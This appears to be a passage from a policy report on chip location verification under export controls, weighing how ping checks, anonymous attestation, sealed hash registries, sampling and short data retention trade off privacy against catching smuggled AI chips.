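A yes-or-no answer reveals little only if the verifier can't keep changing the question. Suppose it asks whether a chip is within 1,600 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur, then within 800, then within 400. The answers soon give it about as precise a distance as the raw time would have. The rule or the export license should therefore fix the region in advance, and the operator should be able to see when it changes.

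Deleting the times also makes mistakes harder to find. If Alpay and Alpay's misplaced probe had reported only "pass" or "fail", nobody would have noticed the error. A regulator would probably want to keep the raw times for a small test set of chips in known locations.

False alarms also reduce privacy, because an operator whose chip fails the test will face questions, and the answers will reveal more than the ping did. IAPS found that a strict version of the test, which assumes signals can travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, might fail to confirm correctly reported locations in more than half of cases. Placing more servers near the chips would reduce these failures, but it would also let whoever runs the servers locate each site more precisely.

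### Adding delay on purpose

An operator that doesn't trust the landmark server to delete response times could have its chips answer late. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the proposal for tamper-resistant chip hardware (FlexHEG), suggests adding delay until the reply only barely confirms the expected region. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,800 kilometers away, even if the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which rules out mainland China. A chip in Johor that could answer in 4 milliseconds might wait another 7 and answer in 11. The server could then place the chip only within a circle that covers most of Southeast Asia.

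The wait before each reply has to be a secret number that the chip picks once and keeps. If every chip waited 7 milliseconds, a reader of the log could subtract 7 to estimate the distance. If a chip picked a new wait each time, its fastest reply over a year would have the shortest wait and reveal nearly the true distance.

Delaying answers also leaves less margin for ordinary network problems. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that regulators could assume the worst about a slow reply. Two milliseconds of congestion would push the Johor chip past the limit, and its operator would have to explain the delay even if it only wanted privacy.

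The slack helps smugglers as well. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how far someone could move a chip along a fiber line without failing the check:

*d* = 200 × (*T* − *T*min) / 2 kilometers

Here *T* is the slowest time the verifier accepts and *T*min is the fastest honest reply, both in milliseconds. If *T* is 12 and *T*min is 4, the chip could move 800 kilometers and still pass. China is farther than that from Johor, so the check would still catch a move there. But it would miss a move to Thailand, which matters if the license names only Malaysia. An undisguised log would probably show that move as a jump in the chip's usual delay.

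Their own system instead puts a 5G radio in the same package as the chip and gives each approved site a private cell, run by a licensed carrier. In simulation, this cut the spread of legitimate reply times to 2.60 milliseconds, so a smuggler could hide only about 260 kilometers of fiber, compared with about 3,900 for ordinary 5G. However, every reply identifies the chip and the cell that served it, and the verifier checks the cell against the carrier's records. Because each site has its own cell, each check identifies the building.

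### A chip that times itself

In an ordinary ping check, the landmark server measures the round-trip time, so its operator can see the result. The FlexHEG proposal lets the chip measure the time instead.

1. The chip sends a random number to a landmark server, without naming itself, and starts its timer.
2. The server signs the number with its own key and returns it immediately.
3. The chip stops the timer, checks the server's signature, and calculates its greatest possible distance.
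4. The chip compares the result with its approved region and signs a statement that it is inside, along with a fresh number from the verifier.

The landmark server doesn't learn which chip it served, and the verifier doesn't learn the distance or which server the chip used. But the server still sees a network address. If the organization running the server also received the signed statement from that address a second later, it could easily match the statement to the chip's earlier request.

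But the statement doesn't need to travel quickly, because the timing is already done. The operator could collect statements from all its chips and send them from its head office once a month. An ordinary ping check doesn't allow this, because it times the signed reply itself. The FlexHEG design would also let chips combine many detailed claims into one, so the verifier might receive a single statement that all the chips in the declared set are inside the region.

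In exchange, the verifier has to trust the chip's timer and arithmetic. An operator that could slow the timer could make any chip look close. IAPS recognized the risks of relying on a clock inside the chip and pointed out that a system can rely on the landmark server's clock alone. The chip also has to authenticate the landmark servers, as Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Someone who controls a private data center can imitate outside servers.

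*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger method that, in theory, could let a device prove a statement about its position, such as that a GPU is in a US data center, while revealing nothing else. The verifiers send a stream of timed challenges covering every place the device might be. The device answers the challenges for its real position and sends dummy replies for all the others, timed as each position would require. It encrypts all the replies, so the verifiers can't tell which are real. The device commits at the start to an encryption key, which it can't change afterwards, and can then prove that its real position was inside the claimed region without revealing the key.

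Chips can't use this method yet. Several cheating devices working together can fool any such scheme that doesn't use quantum messages, although a non-quantum version works against a single cheater. The proof also assumes that everyone knows the exact time and their own position, and that the verifiers follow the protocol even if they try to learn more from the messages they receive. Still, it shows that a device can, in principle, prove it is in a region without revealing where in that region it is.

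Mark Tehranipoor of Caspia Technologies describes a simpler approach, also in Semiconductor Engineering. His company's systems ping their neighbors, so a system can detect when someone takes it away from the group. "So you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together," he says. This method alone would miss a smuggler who moved the whole group. Combined with a region check on one or two chips per hall, it could replace thousands of separate pings, but the neighbor reports would have to stay on site to avoid revealing which chips form a cluster.

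O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could enforce agreed rules locally, which would reduce the need to share data. For example, a chip that refuses to run outside its region doesn't have to report its location. But operators worry much more about this approach, called geofencing, than about a ping, because whoever sets the region can stop the chip.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

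All of these checks can still produce one signed statement per named chip, and anyone with the statements can count the chips and see when new ones arrive. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, let a verifier confirm that some member of a group signed a message without learning which one. A manager, such as the chip maker, gives each chip its own secret signing key, and the verifier checks signatures with one public key for the whole group. In most versions the manager can identify the signer, so the operator has to trust the manager not to do so without good reason.

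Direct anonymous attestation removes that power. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published it in 2004 for the security chips in personal computers, and the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the standard for those chips, adopted it. Under an earlier plan, a central authority would have vouched for each computer under a temporary name. That authority would have taken part in every transaction, and could have identified users by combining its records with those of the websites they visited. An operator whose attestations all pass through Nvidia's service is in a similar position.

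In this scheme, a chip creates a secret number *f*, and the manufacturer certifies it without seeing it. To sign, the chip proves that it holds a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate. This alone would let one chip answer for a thousand, so the verifier also requires a tag. It announces a label *B* for each round of checks, such as "Malaysia, March 2027". The chip calculates

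*K* = *H*(*B*)ᶠ

and proves that the *f* in the tag is the one in its certificate. *H* is a function that turns the label into a number that nobody can choose in advance. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backward from *K* to *f*.

The same chip and label always produce the same tag, so if a chip responds twice in March, the matching tags reveal the repeat. In April the label changes, which changes every tag, and nobody without a chip's secret can link its March and April tags.

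Suppose an operator declares 4,000 chips in Malaysia but has sold 500 of them to a smuggler. If it makes 500 of the remaining chips answer twice, the verifier will receive 4,000 replies but find only 3,500 different tags. An honest operator's replies will contain 4,000 different tags, so the verifier learns that all the chips are there, but not which ones they are. Because the label changes each month, the verifier can't tell whether the operator has replaced chips or moved some between buildings since the last check. The change also prevents capture-recapture estimates across months, which depend on recognizing the same chip more than once.

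The verifier can still count the total each month and track its growth. To hide a single operator's total, the group would have to include several operators, and their replies would have to reach the verifier without network addresses that reveal who sent them. That rules out an ordinary ping check, because the landmark server must time the reply directly. Chips that do the timing themselves would work, because the operators could send their statements through a shared relay afterwards.

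Anonymity also fails if the group is too small. An anonymous reply still reveals the chip's model, so if only one company in a country runs B200s, a reply from a B200 there identifies that company.

Under direct anonymous attestation, BIS would know that 500 chips had not answered but not which ones, so it couldn't look up who had sold them. It could then require the operator to run a named check on its whole fleet, so only operators with a shortfall would have to reveal their chips' identities. Canceling a stolen key is also harder. A manufacturer can revoke a named certificate as soon as it suspects a theft, but with anonymous attestation it generally needs the stolen key itself, *f*. Anyone with *f* can then calculate the thief's tags and reject them.

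Tee and Happel propose a defense against key theft that requires somebody to record every chip's physical fingerprints before sale and compare each answer with them. They tested it on 24 H200s. The method could give a regulator stronger proof that a particular chip answered, but it is hard to see how it could do so without revealing which chip it was.

### Shared keys and saved certificates

A simpler way to hide a chip's identity is to leave its serial number out of the attestation. Many chips would also have to share a signing key, because if each chip signed with its own device key, the certificate for that key would identify the chip just as well. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has used this approach for login devices, with at least 100,000 devices sharing one attestation key so that websites can't use the key to track people.

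A shared key is good enough for a tenant that wants to know that a rented chip is genuine, but it is a poor choice for a location check because the verifier can't tell whether 4,000 responses came from 4,000 chips or from one. A thief who extracted the key from a single chip could impersonate every chip in the batch, and if the manufacturer revoked the key, the uncompromised chips would stop passing too.

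Saved certificates solve a different problem, the verification log that revealed the Canadian lab and its 1,000 rented chips. The lab could download the manufacturer's certificates, approved firmware hashes and list of revoked keys in advance, then check the signatures on its own computers. It would need to download the data for all chips of that model, because fetching certificates for only its 1,000 chips would reveal the lab again. The manufacturer would then see only that someone in Montreal was interested in H100s.

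Saved copies of the revocation list go out of date. If the manufacturer revokes a stolen key on Tuesday and the lab updates its list on Sundays, the lab will trust that key until Sunday. Downloading the complete list daily would shorten the gap to a day without revealing how many chips the lab had rented. Using saved copies doesn't weaken location enforcement, which never relied on the tenant's checks.

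### A registry of sealed entries

Timing methods do little to keep a chip's location private if a registry lists its street address. The registry can instead store a sealed version of each entry, which the operator opens only if an inspector asks.

The tool for this is a hash, like the ones attestation uses for firmware. Suppose an entry reads "chip 0417, owned by a neocloud in Johor, Hall 3", followed by the address. The operator adds a salt, which is a long random number, and calculates

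*h* = hash(salt, entry)

The operator sends *h* to the registry and keeps the salt and the entry. If an inspector later asks about chip 0417, the operator hands over both, and the inspector repeats the calculation. A match proves that the operator recorded this address before the inspector asked. The operator can't substitute a different address, because nobody can find another entry and salt that give the same *h*.

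The salt matters because serial numbers are easy to guess. Manufacturers tend to issue them in sequences, so a thief might have to try only a billion possible numbers. A single gaming graphics card can compute more than ten billion hashes a second. If the registry had stored unsalted hashes of the serial numbers alone, the thief could recover all of them in a tenth of a second. Adding the address wouldn't help much, because with 2,000 known data centers in the region, the card could try all two trillion combinations in a little over three minutes. A random 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 10²¹ years. Each entry needs its own salt, or one leaked salt would expose the whole registry to guessing.

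Anyone with the registry can still count sealed entries. If the neocloud files 4,000 hashes in March and 4,600 in June, they can see it growing. The company can hide its growth by adding dummy entries to reach a fixed total, such as 16,384, then combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash is left. The registry then holds only that hash, and the company replaces it on the first of every month whether or not anything has changed.

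An inspection then works like this:

1. BIS picks serial number 0417 from the chip maker's shipping records and asks the owner to open its entry.
2. The neocloud sends the entry, its salt, and the 14 neighboring hashes that connect it to the top one.
3. BIS recalculates the top hash and compares it with the one on file.
4. If the two match, an auditor or a region check confirms that the chip is where the entry says it is.

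BIS learns the address of one chip. The other 3,999 entries stay sealed, though they may well have the same address.

Avellar and Grunewald want a registry partly so that BIS could look in one place for inconsistent reports and patterns of diversion. If the registry were sealed, BIS couldn't search it for every chip at a suspicious address or notice that two companies had claimed the same chip. An independent party with a secret key could expose the double claim by turning each serial number into a code that is always the same for the same chip. But anyone who stole the key could again uncover serial numbers by guessing.

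Huizenga's text would let BIS accept a sealed registry, since Commerce could decide to hold its record of locations and end users only as hashes. This might suit a country whose laws require certain data to stay there, because the readable entries would never leave. A company that lost its salts could not open its entries, and BIS would have to treat that as a failed check. Otherwise, smugglers could avoid checks by claiming to have lost theirs.

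### Checking fewer chips and keeping less

Regulators don't have to check every chip to catch large-scale smuggling. If a share *s* of a fleet is missing and the verifier checks *n* chips at random, the chance that it picks at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If 100 chips are missing from a fleet of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the whole fleet daily produces 3.65 million results a year, while checking a sample of 300 monthly produces 3,600. The smaller log is nearly useless for detecting reboots and shows fleet growth only roughly.

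Sampling is bad at finding small thefts. If ten chips are missing, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, though a year of monthly samples raises the chance to about 97%. Sampling also does little to hide a site, because a single ping reveals the building's network address. The sample has to be drawn from a list of chips, and the chip maker's shipping records would do, since the chip maker already has them.

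The random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose reveal even less about a site, because nobody visits the building and nothing inside it has to answer a ping. The shipping label could reveal the address, but the company could send the package from its office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a reserve of chips to lend while the originals are away, and start the requests in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The operator loses the use of a chip for a few days, and BIS needs secure storage and trained staff at each embassy.

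Deleting records quickly limits what a thief can take from any of these systems. When a chip passes a check, the verifier could delete the time and network address after 30 days and keep only a mark that the chip passed that month. For a million chips, a year of these marks takes up about 1.5 megabytes, compared with 36 gigabytes for a year of daily results. The marks still show roughly when each chip first answered, but they don't reveal reboots or addresses. The verifier would have to keep results for chips that fail longer, as evidence.

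Investigators would lose the evidence in the deleted results. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a Los Angeles case from August 2025 in which prosecutors allege illegal exports that began in October 2022. In a case like that, a monthly mark could show when a chip stopped passing, but not the small changes in delay that might have shown someone preparing to move it. The operator could instead keep its own detailed log, give an auditor a salted hash of it every month, and disclose the relevant days if a court asked. Girish and colleagues suggest something similar for people, who could make sealed records of their movements and later unseal part of one to prove an alibi. An operator can't check whether a record holder obeyed a deletion rule, but it doesn't need to if it never hands over the detailed log.

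Splitting the work between organizations also limits what any one of them can learn. An independent company could run the landmark servers and see addresses and times, but know each chip only by a code. The keeper of the registry would know who owns each code but receive only a pass or fail. A break-in at either would expose less than a break-in at one organization that did both jobs. The split protects large operators poorly, because their network addresses identify them. It also fails if the two organizations cooperate or a court orders both to hand over their records. O'Gara and colleagues add that the operator should know about and ideally agree to each disclosure. Its staff could inspect every message that leaves the building, provided the encryption lets them read it.

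### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with a system that pings every named chip daily, keeps all the results and registers street addresses. "Yes" means a method hides most of that kind of information from whoever reads the records.

| Method | Sites | Cluster size | Growth | Customers | Workload timing | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region answer from the landmark server | Partly | No | No | No | No | Current chips |
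| Chip adds delay | Partly | No | No | No | No | Firmware update |
| Chip times itself | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Firmware update, or new hardware for strong protection |
| Anonymous attestation with tags | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Firmware update and new credentials |
| Shared key | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | New keys; unsuitable for location checks |
| Saved certificates | No | No | No | Yes, from the chip maker | Yes, from the chip maker | Current chips |
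| Sealed registry | Yes | Yes, with dummy entries | Yes, with dummy entries | Yes, if it lists end users | No | No change to chips |
| Random sampling | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Current chips |
| Short retention | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Current chips |
| Separate organizations | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Current chips |

No single method in the table protects everything, but several work well together. A verifier could sample 300 chips a month, have an independent company's landmark servers answer only yes or no, and seal the registry. BIS would then learn little about an honest operator beyond what its export filings already show, and the landmark company would see a few hundred replies.

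These methods reduce only what a location check reveals, so they don't protect a neocloud that has to give its supplier a customer list or minute-by-minute telemetry.

### Current chips and new hardware

Many of the useful methods change only how people use the chips' replies, so they would work with chips already in data centers. Others depend on what the chip maker can add with firmware. IAPS thought the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could likely handle signed location replies after an update. Adding a delay to those replies should take little extra work. Anonymous attestation would take more, because the manufacturer would also have to confirm the identity of every chip it had already sold and issue each one a new credential.

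A chip that times itself needs hardware its owner can't tamper with, at least if the owner might be a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 appears to have protection against installing older firmware, but they think the chip is probably not secure enough for verifying a treaty, so verification could require new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states might have to replace insecure chips before they could trust on-chip checks. A lower standard may be enough to catch commercial smugglers, since most have fewer resources than a government.

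O'Gara and colleagues expect that significant changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, and older chips would keep running in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding location checks to chips that already had FlexHEG hardware would take less than a year. They also point out that strong hardware of this kind would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could enforce their rules remotely wherever the chip was.

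Since the Chip Security Act would give Commerce only a year to write its final rule, the rule will probably rely on methods that suit current chips. The public consultation before the rule is final would be an operator's best chance to ask for sealed entries, yes-or-no answers or a 30-day limit.
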